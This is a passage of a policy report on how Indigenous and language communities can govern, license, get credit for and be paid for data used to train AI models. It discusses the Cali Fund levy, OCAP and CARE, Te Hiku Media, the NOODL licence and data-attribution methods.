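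### AI models trained on sequences

Some AI models learn from DNA much as language models learn from text. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a Californian non-profit, released Evo 2, a model built with Nvidia and several universities. It learned to predict the next letter of DNA by training on about nine trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes, and it can also write new sequences. As with a language model, even a perfect record of where every genome came from would not show how much any one of them contributed to a new sequence.

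Decision 16/2 lists AI services among its sectors, and TierraViva AI was one of the three companies that paid. But some developers of biological models need not pay. A start-up that has raised $500 million but sells little and makes a loss exceeds only the asset threshold, so it is exempt. A non-profit may be exempt for the same reason. Yet if either releases a model, much richer companies could use it to design drugs.

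Whether those companies count as users depends on what "indirect" means. Under a broad definition, a drug company that asked Evo 2 for a single design would owe 0.1% of its entire revenue, but under a narrow one it could avoid the charge by getting its designs from a model someone else trained. The same problem applies to developers of general-purpose chatbots, whose training text probably includes scientific papers containing sequences. Depending on the definition, a developer with revenue of $10 billion would owe either $10 million or nothing.

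The decision also sets duties for operators of databases, tools and models that depend on sequence data and make it publicly available. They should tell users about the fund and require information on the country of origin, where known, and on any related traditional knowledge, where appropriate. Their data governance should take into account the CARE principles, a 2019 standard for governing Indigenous data. These duties suit a database, which stores each sequence as a separate record. A trained model usually produces new sequences, so it is less clear that it makes sequence data "publicly available".

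The London company Basecamp Research avoids much of this uncertainty by collecting its own samples. It makes agreements with countries and landowners, records where the samples came from, trains models on the data and promises its partners a share of revenue. Its example suggests that a company can trace its data if it starts recording the sources before training. The drawback is that its database is private, whereas scientists anywhere can use the open ones.

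### A levy on AI developers

The Cali Fund is strong evidence against relying on voluntary payments. Most of the world's governments had endorsed it and its rates were low, yet companies still gave almost nothing. AI developers compete at least as closely as drug companies do, and a developer that has already scraped a text gains nothing more from it by paying.

No government has yet required companies to pay into the fund, so there is much less evidence about a compulsory levy. The evidence can't show whether 0.1% is too much, or whether companies would move their business to avoid it. A compulsory levy might be easier to run for AI, because no developer of a large language model could plausibly deny using other people's writing, so governments would have less need to argue about who counts as a user.

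Choosing the recipients would be harder. A government can count species and habitats, but no accepted index ranks peoples by the richness of their moral traditions, and few people would want one. Governments could divide the money by population, number of languages or need. Each rule would favour different communities, and none would measure influence on a model. The Cali Fund has not had enough money to distribute, so it provides no evidence that money collected this way reaches communities. A people might receive nothing from a share that depends on national law if their government denies that they are Indigenous.

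A levy also cannot replace consent, and a certificate of fair sharing could make the taking of restricted stories look authorised. The sequence fund partly guards against this by covering only data made public in compliance with any applicable national law and excluding data whose original contract forbids free release. Governments could similarly limit an AI levy to public material that no community has restricted, and require developers to negotiate for the rest. But developers could respect that limit only if the restriction stayed attached to every copy of the text.

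## What do Indigenous data rules and community licences add?

A restriction on data survives copying only if someone records it with the data and later users have a reason to obey it. Indigenous peoples have worked on both problems under the name Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that they have the right to govern data from and about them, their lands and their knowledge. Some of their rules are general principles, but others attach to particular recordings, so they are more useful to a council negotiating with a developer.

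### What the principles require

First Nations in Canada drew up the first of these rules, known as OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), in 1998, after outsiders had surveyed them for decades and kept the results. Under OCAP, anyone who holds data about a First Nation must treat the nation as the data's collective owner, let it control research from design to publication, and give it access to the data wherever they are held. Possession means that the nation keeps the data itself or chooses who keeps them.

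Possession is the most practical part of OCAP, because a people that holds the only copy of its data can refuse a request without going to court. Software can also be designed to keep data in a community's possession. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) describes Āhau, a Māori company whose app stores encrypted family histories on users' devices or on a computer belonging to their kin group. The company keeps no central database that a developer could buy or copy.

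The CARE principles came from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance in 2019. Its members objected that the open data movement promoted sharing while "ignoring power differentials and historical contexts", as Kukutai (2023), in *Indigenous data sovereignty*, quotes them. CARE would give the river people's developer these duties:

- Collective benefit: it should arrange the work so that the river people gain from it, for example by training young members to run the speech software.
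- Authority to control: it should recognise the people's right to govern the testimonies, and give the people any data they need to govern themselves.
- Responsibility: it should be able to show how its use of the data supports the people, their language and their skills.
- Ethics: it should judge harm by the people's own values, consider future uses, and keep a record of any limits on reuse.

Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, published a more specific set of principles in 2018. Its six headings are authority, relationships, obligations, collective benefit, reciprocity and guardianship. Data holders should record where data came from and why it was collected, and store it in New Zealand where possible. The principles also address consent to uses that nobody can fully describe in advance. According to BIOSCI738's *Respectful Handling of Data*, a university course text that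 reproduces the principles, "less defined types of consent" require "stronger governance arrangements". A developer that could not say how its model would be used would therefore owe the council more control later.

Under the Māori principles, collective rights also sometimes prevail over individual rights. This would let a council withhold a ceremonial story that one elder is willing to tell, but it does not rule out handing over her recording against her wishes.

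None of these principles is law in itself. An Australian research code and UNESCO's recommendation on open science have endorsed or adopted CARE, so a university researcher who ignores it may have trouble with an ethics board. A company that needs neither a grant nor ethical approval risks less by ignoring it. New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, and its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy, as Kukutai notes. Canada has not fully recognised First Nations data sovereignty in legislation either, according to an article by Mohammad Milad Khani summarised in The GovLab's *Selected Readings on Indigenous Data Governance* (2026). Khani wants Canada's private-sector privacy law to require collective as well as individual consent.

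### A radio station that kept its recordings

Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster that belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, has done the most to put these ideas into practice. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native Māori speakers, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, so Te Hiku got public funding and set out with a local technology company to build software that could do it.

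The software needed examples of speech matched with text. Te Hiku asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud, and about 2,500 people produced 310 hours of recordings in ten days, as Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022. Te Hiku used the recordings to build a transcription tool, and later an app that corrects learners' pronunciation.

Large technology companies then tried to buy the rights to the data, but Te Hiku refused. In *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*, Gazibara quotes Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku as saying that his grandparents' generation had been beaten for speaking the language and that companies now "want to sell our language back to us as a service".

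Te Hiku's refusal protected its own recordings, but it did not keep the Māori language out of other companies' models. OpenAI's paper on Whisper, the speech recogniser it released in 2022, lists 1,381 hours of Māori in the training data, more than four times what Te Hiku had gathered in its campaign. Te Hiku has publicly accused OpenAI of misappropriation.

Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, sets terms for those Te Hiku allows to use its data. Its drafters wrote that if Māori simply open-sourced their data, they would allow themselves to be "colonised digitally". Mahelona (2022) writes in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* that the licence aims to build Māori capability and ensure that benefits return to the community the data came from.

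The most concrete version covers Te Hiku's programming interface, which lets other people's software use its speech tools. It forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building collections of Māori text or speech, and anything inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles. Everyone who wants access must sign a binding agreement. The ban on building collections matters most for AI, because a customer could otherwise transcribe thousands of hours of radio with Te Hiku's tool and train a rival on the transcripts. A ban on reusing a model's answers would serve the same purpose in the river council's contract.

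Te Hiku also accepts other people's conditions. In September 2024, New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, set terms for giving Te Hiku access to recordings (RNZ, 2024). The terms ruled out financial gain from the access, limited the supply to unrestricted material that had already been broadcast, and required agreement for any reuse. They also called for a review of how well the tools handled dialects and names no longer in use. These conditions are short and specific, and the river council could copy most of them.

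Te Hiku itself would be harder to copy. Māori make up about 17% of New Zealand's population, have a founding treaty to appeal to, and include tribes with considerable economic power. A people of 8,000 is unlikely to have its own machine-learning engineers.

### One language, two sets of terms

The Mozilla Data Collective, a site for sharing datasets, hosts both open and governed recordings of Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. Both sets consist of people reading sentences aloud, and the two files are almost the same size. The open set, *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, contains 120 hours of speech from 46 people and carries a CC0 notice, by which the owner gives up all the rights it legally can. The governed set, *DhoNam* (2025), carries the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL, which two African legal scholars, Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino, developed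 with colleagues in 2024.

Suppose a student in Nairobi and a company in California both want to build a Dholuo voice assistant. Either may download the open set and use it without crediting anyone or telling the speakers. To use DhoNam, the student pays nothing but must credit the source and share any modified version under the same licence. The company has those duties too, and before it uses the data it must also provide whatever benefit the dataset's providers ask for, which could be money, access to computers or a share in the work.

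Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, justify the difference by arguing that equal terms favour whoever has more computing power and capital, much as Chander and Sunder argued in their criticism of the public domain. Under equal terms, the company would probably have a product on sale while the student was still applying for funding. The people who had read the sentences aloud might then pay for a tool they had helped to make.

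The licence uses the World Bank's income categories to decide who owes a benefit. It counts every country that is not "high-income" as developing. Tarkowski (2026) points out in *noodl* that this exempted Chinese companies in April 2026, which he finds hard to justify when American and Chinese companies have similar power in AI. If a country becomes high-income, its users get a further five years to comply, according to CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*. Lelapa AI, an African research company, has written a variant called Esethu that gives preferential terms only to users in Africa.

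Commentators also disagree about whether the licence restricts the student's sales, a question a start-up would need answered before investing. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell products only outside those countries, so that communities do not pay for what they helped to build. On their reading, the student could sell her voice assistant in London but not in Kisumu, where people speak Dholuo. Tarkowski, whose report the Mozilla Foundation commissioned, finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text and argues that the licence's force lies in the benefit duty.

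The California company could more easily use the open recordings instead. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* describes another open collection that includes Dholuo. Google's partners keep ownership of the data they collected, but anyone may use it. A community's licence is worth most when its data offers something that open data lacks. The open Mozilla set has only 46 speakers, so a company that needed more variety might still agree to DhoNam's terms.

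People who helped create DhoNam chose the licence in workshops. Most datasets involve far less participation, but these contributors could not speak for five million people. Omino distinguishes communities that preserve a language from communities that create a dataset, according to Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*. NOODL does not require the wider language community to decide what benefit to ask for, although its designers hope the community will.

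The licence has spread slowly. In April, Tarkowski described it as an experiment with one dataset. The Mozilla Data Collective now also lists a small collection of literary translations from Mada, an African language, into French.

### Labels for material in other people's hands

A community cannot license recordings that belong to a museum or library, but it can ask the institution to display the community's conditions for their use. The organisation Local Contexts provides Traditional Knowledge Labels for this purpose. A community adapts the wording of each label to its own rules, and the institution puts the label in its catalogue. The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have labelled the wax-cylinder recordings that a visitor made of them in 1890, which the Library of Congress now holds.

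Local Contexts also offers Notices, which an institution or researcher can apply before a community has decided on labels. A Notice shows readers that a people may have rights in the material. A related set of Biocultural Labels covers samples and genetic sequences. One of these labels is for cases where several communities have rights in the same information, and it would suit the first-fish rule well.

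The labels have no legal force, but they give librarians and researchers who want to behave well definite rules to follow. Some set conditions that a language model could hardly meet. One label marks material that people should hear only in a certain season, and others mark material for women or for men. An archive can close a file in summer or ask who is requesting it, but a model trained on the file may repeat its contents to anyone in any month. The only way to follow these labels faithfully is to leave the material out of training.

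A label is also easily lost when software copies a page's text without its catalogue entry. IEEE 2890-2025, a technical standard from the engineers' association that also publishes the Wi-Fi standards, addresses this weakness. It sets out how to describe and record the provenance of data about Indigenous peoples and their cultures, lands and knowledge. Native Nations Institute's *The World's First Indigenous Data Standard* (2026) reports that Indigenous people led the standard's development at every stage and that it is free to read.

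If the river people's archive used the standard, each transcript could include a record of the speaker's people and the conditions of use, and a developer could write software to look for that record. But the standard is a "recommended practice", IEEE's term for advice. It would have much more effect if a regulator required developers to keep such records, or if large buyers of data refused files without them.

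### Who could sue

A community's ability to enforce a condition depends mainly on whether the user signed anything.

| Rule | Who could enforce it | Against whom | In which court |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCAP, CARE and the Māori principles | Funders and ethics boards that have adopted them | Researchers who need grants or approval | None, unless a law or contract includes them |
| Labels, Notices and IEEE 2890 | Nobody directly | Nobody | None, unless a law or contract includes them |
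| Te Hiku's interface agreement | Te Hiku Media | Users who signed | Probably a New Zealand court, unless the contract names another |
| NOODL | The dataset's provider, such as the Maseno centre that manages DhoNam | Users who break the terms | For copyright, usually a court in the country where the copying happened |

Suppose the California company trained a model on DhoNam without providing any benefit. If the Maseno centre owned a copyright in the recordings, it could sue for infringement in an American federal court. A foreign rights holder can sue without first registering the work in the United States, but without timely registration it cannot claim the fixed damages that make many American copyright cases worth bringing. The centre would then have to prove its actual loss or the company's resulting profit.

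The company would argue fair use. If a court agreed, the company would not have needed a copyright licence, so ignoring the licence's conditions would not be infringement. The centre would have a stronger claim if the company had accepted a contract before downloading the files, because a contract can bind a user even where copyright does not. But the contract would not bind another developer that found a copy elsewhere with the terms removed.

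NOODL's penalties are also mild. Users who break the terms lose their rights automatically, but can regain them by correcting the violation within 30 days. A company that is caught might therefore owe little more than the benefit it should have provided at the start. Okorie and Omino accept that licensors may be unable to trace people who misuse public datasets. They propose that governments set and enforce a standard for all AI developers.

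### What large developers have agreed to

No large AI developer appears to have publicly signed a Kaitiakitanga or Nwulite Obodo licence for data used to train its models, and the closest agreements cover other subjects.

Microsoft has agreed with New Zealand's Māori Trustee, an office that manages land for Māori owners, to move the Trustee's data from overseas centres to one in New Zealand. According to *Fears that New Zealanders are losing control of their private information*, the deal took years to negotiate and is meant to ensure that the data is used in ways that respect Māori values. This shows that a very large company will negotiate with a Māori institution over data. But the Trustee is a customer paying for storage, and Microsoft made no commitment about training models on traditional knowledge. Meta helped fund the research behind NOODL, but that funding does not commit Meta to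 using data on NOODL's terms.

UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a New York research centre, promoted a different approach called "data commons", shared arrangements through which communities set the conditions for using their language and cultural data. They brought Indigenous leaders, companies, foundations and researchers together in New York on 22 September 2026 to discuss it. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports that UNESCO published the conclusions on 21 October.

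The practical part is the New Commons Incubator, which gives five or six Indigenous-led projects six months of online training and mentoring. Indigenous data experts assess the applications. The Open Data Policy Lab's *New Commons Incubator for Indigenous Languages and Cultures* states that the partners will not collect, store or use data about Indigenous communities. Applicants therefore do not have to give Microsoft their recordings to receive training, but the programme also does not test whether Microsoft would use such recordings on a community's terms.

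Research on older kinds of commons suggests that the projects will need clear boundaries, rules that members can change, people who watch for violations, and penalties that rise with the offence. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who found these features in the lasting arrangements villages used to manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation. An incubator can help a community decide who belongs and what the rules are. Watching for violations is much harder when the user is a company abroad whose training data outsiders cannot inspect, and the community cannot fine that company.

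Even supporters have doubts about the large institutions involved. *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a summary by Verhulst, Harris and colleagues of a GovLab webinar held before the New York meeting, reports a call for such institutions to "walk the talk". The summary also rejects a single governance model for every community, since it would easily become a means of pressure from above.

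### Joining the treaties to data sovereignty

The rules would be easier to enforce if a government backed them. *Preventing AI Extractivism* (Schulz and Loewen-Colón, 2026) argues for "braiding" Indigenous data justice with access and benefit sharing under the biodiversity treaties. The two would complement each other. The Nagoya Protocol has permits and checkpoints, but it leaves much of a people's say to national law. OCAP and CARE put the people in charge and still apply when someone finds a new use for the data, but no official enforces them.

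For the river people, a combined law might require the developer to apply to both councils before recording anyone. Their contract would specify the permitted training steps and the benefits, and any new purpose would need fresh consent. The councils would keep the original recordings. A provenance record would accompany every copy, and a regulator would check those records before the developer released a model.

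This would improve on a private contract, because the councils would not have to discover violations themselves. It would also catch a developer that bought the recordings from a university without asking about their conditions. But governments have already tried a weak combination. The decision that set the Cali Fund's rules also asks operators of databases and models to consider CARE, but paying into the fund and considering CARE both remain voluntary, and companies have paid almost nothing.

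The systems also differ on who has authority. The biodiversity treaties are based on a state's sovereign rights over its resources, whereas OCAP is based on a First Nation's ownership of its own information. If both governments on the river and both councils had to approve the project, any of the four could block it. If the governments' approval were enough, a government that did not recognise the river people as Indigenous could release their testimonies without their consent. The law would therefore have to leave consent to the people and limit the state to checking it.

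Possession is also difficult in practice, because a developer cannot train a model without access to the files, and it would not normally send a leading model's weights to a council's computer. The councils could let the developer copy the files to a secure machine for one training run and then have it delete the copies. They would still possess the recordings, but not what the model had learned from them.

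A combined law would suit new testimonies from a known people but, like the treaties, would do much less about text that developers have already scraped.

### The dispute with open source

Many programmers who want knowledge to be widely available oppose such licences. The Open Source Definition, the open-source movement's main reference text since 1998, rules out licences that discriminate against groups of people or fields of use. NOODL treats groups of users differently, and Te Hiku's agreement forbids certain uses.

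The programmers' reason is that open software and data are valuable partly because people can combine them without asking permission. Suppose the student in Nairobi wants to merge DhoNam with Dholuo text under a Creative Commons share-alike licence. If both licences require the merged collection to carry their own terms, she cannot publish it. As more communities write their own licences, more combinations become impossible, and people without lawyers suffer first.

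Speakers of small languages could lose the most when using their data requires a negotiation, because a company adding 200 languages to a keyboard may skip theirs. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 Indigenous Peoples Languages in a Digital Age* reports that Meta's representative at a UN internet forum in 2025 presented open models and translation tools for 200 languages as a way for communities to adapt and control their own technology.

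The communities reply that they do want to share. Omino told Tarkowski that they object to the present form of openness because it harms them. Free-software programmers have also added conditions when companies took without giving back. They wrote the Affero licence, for example, because companies were running modified free programs on their own servers without releasing the changes. Tarkowski compares NOODL to the Affero licence, although NOODL, unlike that licence, does not place the same duty on everyone.

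Open data also does not guarantee that speakers get good tools. A developer with 20 years' experience of Sámi language technology told the same forum that Apple and Microsoft treat outsiders' tools very differently from their own and often block them completely (IGF, *Open Forum #73 Indigenous Peoples Languages in a Digital Age*, 2025). The developer blamed the poor quality of AI output in such languages partly on a lack of data and partly on a lack of community involvement, which supports both the case for openness and the communities' position.

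The objection is strongest where nobody can administer the licence's conditions. A benefit clause needs someone to answer a company's e-mails, and the Algonquian dictionary project could not spare anyone even for that. For a language with few speakers and no organisation like Te Hiku, a conditional licence may in practice prevent companies from using the data, though nobody intended that.

The objection is weaker when the material is for value shaping. A transcription tool for the river people's language requires recordings of ordinary sentences, but not the elders' ceremonial stories. The council could release everyday speech on open terms and keep the testimonies under a contract. It would then risk losing some influence over how chatbots behave, which is a smaller loss than having no software in its own language.

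### Judgements and principles

Labels and licences attach to files, so they fit the 40 testimonies better than the people's other contributions. The 5,000 preference judgements could go into a licensed file, but copyright doesn't protect the choices, so the council or the judges would need a signed contract. Even then, the terms might not extend to the scoring model. NOODL's share-alike duty covers "adapted material", which CIPIT defines as material modified in a way that requires the provider's permission. If training does not require permission, the scoring model is not adapted material, and the developer would not have to share it.

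It is also doubtful that the judgements are Indigenous data, since each is one member's opinion of a chatbot. If a council could control every opinion shaped by a member's upbringing, members would need its permission to answer any survey.

A written principle is harder to control. The council could publish its 12 principles with labels and a complete provenance record, but a developer could leave both attached to the file and restate the ideas in its own value specification without breaking any licence. A developer that had accepted CARE should still ask the council, because the principle came from the council's people, but the council could enforce this only if the developer had agreed to it in a contract.

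## How could credit and payment reach the communities that contributed?

A contract can require a developer to credit and pay the river people, but it has to specify what the credit covers and how to calculate the payment. It helps to separate naming a source from measuring its effect. A developer names the source by recording, in a dataset's documentation or its value specification, that some material came from the river people, and measures the effect by estimating how much that material changed what the model does.

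Naming contributors requires little more than good records. For example, the specification could include a note that principles 41 to 52 adapt wording supplied by the near council. Without the word "adapt", readers might mistake an employee's edits for the elders' own words.

Measuring is much harder, and it isn't always necessary. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) point out that a blanket licence may make it possible to pay contributors without detailed tracing, but people can build a reputation only if others know which work is theirs.

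### Tracing an answer to its sources

The most direct way to measure a testimony's effect is to train one model with it and one without, then compare them. Doing this for every item would be far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

influence = g(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(testimony).

g(testimony) lists the small changes to the model's numbers that would most improve its prediction of the testimony, and g(answer) does the same for the answer. The result is large when both lists change the same numbers in the same direction. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply each change affects the model's overall error. For a model with a billion numbers, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers must approximate it.

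In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the highest-scoring items are the right ones. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, to check what those sentences taught the models. For one grammatical pattern, as in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-scoring sentences contained the pattern. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. When the fact was one such as Paris being the capital of France, two-thirds of the top-scoring sentences for a model trained on Wikipedia named only one of the two places.

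Such sentences may still have helped the model, and larger models may give better results. But the method is too unreliable for deciding who gets paid, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn of unfair compensation and unwarranted blame.

The estimates also depend on which method is used. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models. Methods that used different kinds of evidence, such as shared words or the model's internal states, agreed little about which documents mattered, so each side in a dispute over money could choose the method that favoured it. According to *f-INE* (2025), current methods are also extremely sensitive to random details of training, such as the order of the data. If the developer retrained the model on the same data in a different order, the river people's estimated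 share could change.

Preference data adds another difficulty, because someone has to define a good result. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, studied a scoring model trained on 15,000 human judgements. They used influence functions to measure whether each judgement made the model better or worse at matching a separate set of trusted judgements. Human reviewers then examined 100 judgements that the method had flagged in a public dataset and found 47 mislabelled.

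That is useful for finding careless work, but the results depend on who supplies the trusted set. If it came from city dwellers who find advice about the first fish preachy, a river judge who preferred that advice would seem to have harmed the model. A system that paid by influence might then pay her nothing, or mark her down, for the outlook the developer had asked her to contribute.

A developer can give credit more easily if it keeps the testimonies in a searchable file that the model reads while answering. The model can then name the testimony it used, as chatbots already link to web pages. Splitting money between several documents is still not simple. In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) found that dividing money equally or by relevance gave highly unfair results for summaries of product reviews. The file can inform answers about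 the river, but the developer can't use it to give credit for a general habit of restraint that the model learned in training.

### A value with four sources

Tracing what a model learned back to its source documents becomes less accurate when many documents contain the same information. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each one came from. One leading method found the source about 90% of the time when a single document stated a fact, but found fewer than 10% of the sources when 50 differently worded documents stated it. Scoring only the most relevant words in each document and using a different measure of error raised success rates by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

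Better tracing could therefore identify all four peoples who let the first fish pass, but it wouldn't settle how to divide the credit. Suppose any one of their teachings is enough for the model to learn the rule. If the developer removes the river people's version, the model still learns the rule from the other three, so the measured effect of that version is zero, and the same is true for each of the other peoples. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) demonstrates this on a small dataset, where copying every item once reduced all these measured effects to zero.

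The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids that absurdity. It gives each contributor the average of what it adds when the contributors join one at a time, taken over every possible order. Whichever of the four peoples joins first adds the whole rule, and the other three add nothing. Each comes first in a quarter of the orders, so each gets a quarter of the credit.

This stops seeming fair when someone makes copies. If a publisher reprints all four teachings, each of the eight items gets an eighth of the credit, and the publisher gets half. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proves that a company can take half the value of a dataset by duplicating it, and proposes a version of the method that accounts for who copied whom. But for oral traditions, peoples may disagree about who taught whom, and the question may be centuries old.

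Shapley values also take a lot of computation. An exact calculation covers every combination of contributors, which means 16 for four peoples and more than a billion for thirty. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) samples 64 random orders and uses small stand-in models to reduce the computation. That might be practical for a few large contributors, but not for the millions of people whose writing is in a training set.

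The four peoples can therefore reasonably claim credit only for having taught the rule, without any percentage attached. A developer could name all four, or name only the river people and say that others teach the same rule.

### When credit does harm

Some communities would be worse off if a developer named them publicly. Acknowledging that a model learned from a people's ceremonial story reveals to outsiders that the story exists and who knows it. The developer still needs a record of who contributed what, so that it can respond if a community withdraws its consent. It can keep a full private record for the council and publish only what the council approves.

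Using a community's name can also imply its endorsement. The dictionary editors whose sentences a university team had copied objected to both the copying and the word "collaboration". If the developer advertised a fishing app "guided by the river people", customers might assume the council had tested it, when the council had only supplied 12 principles. A contract could require the developer to get the council's approval for each public use of the name and to pay a separate fee for it, like the one the San receive for their logo.

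People may also blame a tradition for a model's answers. Suppose the app tells the owner of an overcrowded pond to throw back his catch and adds that the river people teach this. They don't teach this about ponds, but they will get the complaints. A chatbot may also invent a saying and attribute it to their elders. The note in the specification should therefore state that the council supplied certain text and does not vouch for anything the model says. The council should also be able to have the name removed without withdrawing the principles.

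### What people and publishers receive now

Karya, an Indian non-profit whose workers record speech, translate and judge chatbots' answers, has the clearest public terms for wages. It pays about $5 an hour, which NDTV reports is up to 20 times the local minimum wage. With Anthropic, its workers and subject experts assess Claude's answers in seven Indian languages. By July 2026 Karya had paid out $4.42 million and taken on more than 200,000 workers, an average of at most about $22 per person. Good hourly pay adds up to little when there are only a few hours of work, and the main difference between Karya's best-paid workers and the rest is that the best-paid had continuous access to work.

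TIME reported that Karya also promises workers the proceeds if a client resells their data. In practice these royalties amount to little, according to Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question*, because companies prefer buying data outright to tracking continuing claims. The same article describes a garment factory where 60 workers wear cameras that record their work. One worker earns about 10,000 rupees a month for this on top of his wages, but the firm can keep selling and reusing the recordings for years.

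Large publishers receive far more. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed a five-year deal with OpenAI in 2024, reportedly worth more than $250 million, and later a three-year deal with Meta (TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*). The Meta deal is worth up to $50 million a year, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026). Scott Purcell, who co-founded a small Australian publisher, told AdNews that such deals are outliers and that anyone who expects licensing to save publishers is "absolutely kidding themselves".

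News Corp can bargain because it has lawyers, a large archive and new articles every day, while the river people have 40 recordings. The market is also moving away from training data, which is what they could sell. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that training is becoming less common in the agreements. Many deals now pay for articles that a chatbot retrieves to answer users' questions.

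Yahoo recently became the first company to join a collective licence of this kind. Deck (2026) explains in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that payments depend on how much of a publisher's material an AI product uses and whether it credits the source. A publisher may therefore earn more when a product displays its detailed election results with a credit than when the product uses its material to check a single fact. A collective licence could suit many small communities because they would not have to negotiate alone. But under these rules, a community would earn little or nothing for a principle that makes a model more careful in every conversation, because the principle is never displayed.

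Intermediaries may also keep the money. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) reports that companies reselling scraped content have built a business worth an estimated $1 billion, and that very little of that money reaches the newsrooms that produced the material.

Anthropic's settlement with authors, at about $3,000 a book, is another benchmark. When a judge gave it final approval in July 2026, authors or publishers had claimed 91% of the more than 482,000 books, according to Associated Press. If the 40 testimonies had been one eligible book, they would have brought in about $75 each. The payment settled a claim over pirated copies, so it doesn't show what a willing seller could get for permission to train. The high claim rate does suggest that a payment of this kind can reach most of the intended recipients when there is a register of works and owners,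 but no such register exists for oral teachings.

### What the river people would earn

If the developer pays the 60 judges $20 an hour for 20 hours each, they earn $400 each, or $24,000 altogether. At the Cali Fund's rates, a levy would take either 0.1% of the developer's revenue or 1% of its profit. The levy on its $10 billion revenue would raise $10 million a year. If the fund divided this by number of judgements, the river people would receive $50,000 for their 0.5% share. The levy on its $2 billion profit would raise $20 million, and they would receive $100,000.

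| Method | Payment | What it rewards | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $24,000, once | Hours spent judging | The experience behind the judgements, and any later profit |
| Licence fee | Whatever the council can negotiate | Bargaining power, and material the developer can't get elsewhere | How much use the developer makes of it |
| 0.1% of revenue, shared by judgements | $50,000 a year | The number of judgements and the developer's sales | The quality and influence of each judgement |
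| 1% of profit, shared by judgements | $100,000 a year | The number of judgements, in years when the developer makes a profit | The same, and contributors to a developer that makes a loss |

The larger levy would come to $12.50 a year for each of the 8,000 people. It would matter much more if the councils spent it together, for instance on two teachers' salaries.

Counting judgements takes little work and is easy to check, but *AME* (2026) notes that payment by volume misses differences in what contributors' data is worth. Contributors' shares are also easy to dilute. If the developer added a million judgements made by another AI model and counted them too, the river people's share would fall by half, to $25,000 under the revenue levy, although their work had not changed.

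None of these calculations includes the testimonies or principles. To include them, somebody would have to decide how many judgements a principle is worth. If each of the 12 principles counted as one judgement, the revenue levy would pay the river people about $50,100. If each counted as 1,000, because the developer had generated 1,000 training texts from it, the payment would be about $168,000, ignoring everyone else's principles. The number chosen would affect the payment more than the choice between revenue and profit, and no measurement can justify one number over the other.

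The council could avoid this calculation by negotiating a fee at signing for the testimonies and principles together. The fee would pay for permission and for the elders' work, whatever effect the material has. But the council may not be able to ask for much, because the developer can get similar principles elsewhere or commission stories from an AI. Only the council can grant the right to say truthfully that the principles came from the river people. It might therefore get more money for the river people's name than for their teaching, though it may have good reasons not to sell the name.

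The council could also ask for a share of the revenue from a particular product. If the fishing app earned $2 million a year, a 5% share would bring in $100,000. The money would depend on sales and on the seller's accounts, as with royalties in plant agreements. A developer that included the app free with its main subscription would have no app revenue to share.

### Tools, access and shares

Some communities may want useful software more than money. In Nandurbar, a district in western India, Karya worked with the local administration and more than 400 native speakers to build language systems for Bhili, which has about ten million speakers. Karya says speakers can now get farming advice in Bhili from an AI system. For the river people, a tool that transcribed the elders' recordings could be worth more than $50,000, since they may not be able to buy one elsewhere. The developer would have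 to maintain the tool, and the contract should let the people keep it if they withdraw their testimonies, because they might otherwise feel unable to withdraw them.

*Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) lists further benefits, including technical skills that people can use to speak up for their communities in later projects, and control over what a project produces. These benefits can last longer than a payment, but they are harder to check. A contract that promises "capacity building" should therefore specify how many people the developer will train, in what, and by when.

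Under Lelapa AI's Esethu licence, the fees that companies from outside Africa pay must fund further recording in the dataset's language, with fairly paid work for speakers. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) projects that this could expand a dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. The projection assumes monthly revenue that starts at 1% of the dataset's original cost and grows by 20% a quarter. At the original cost per hour, that revenue would pay for fewer than two extra hours in the first year. The licensing model could work if it had many more customers, but the projection is not evidence that it will.

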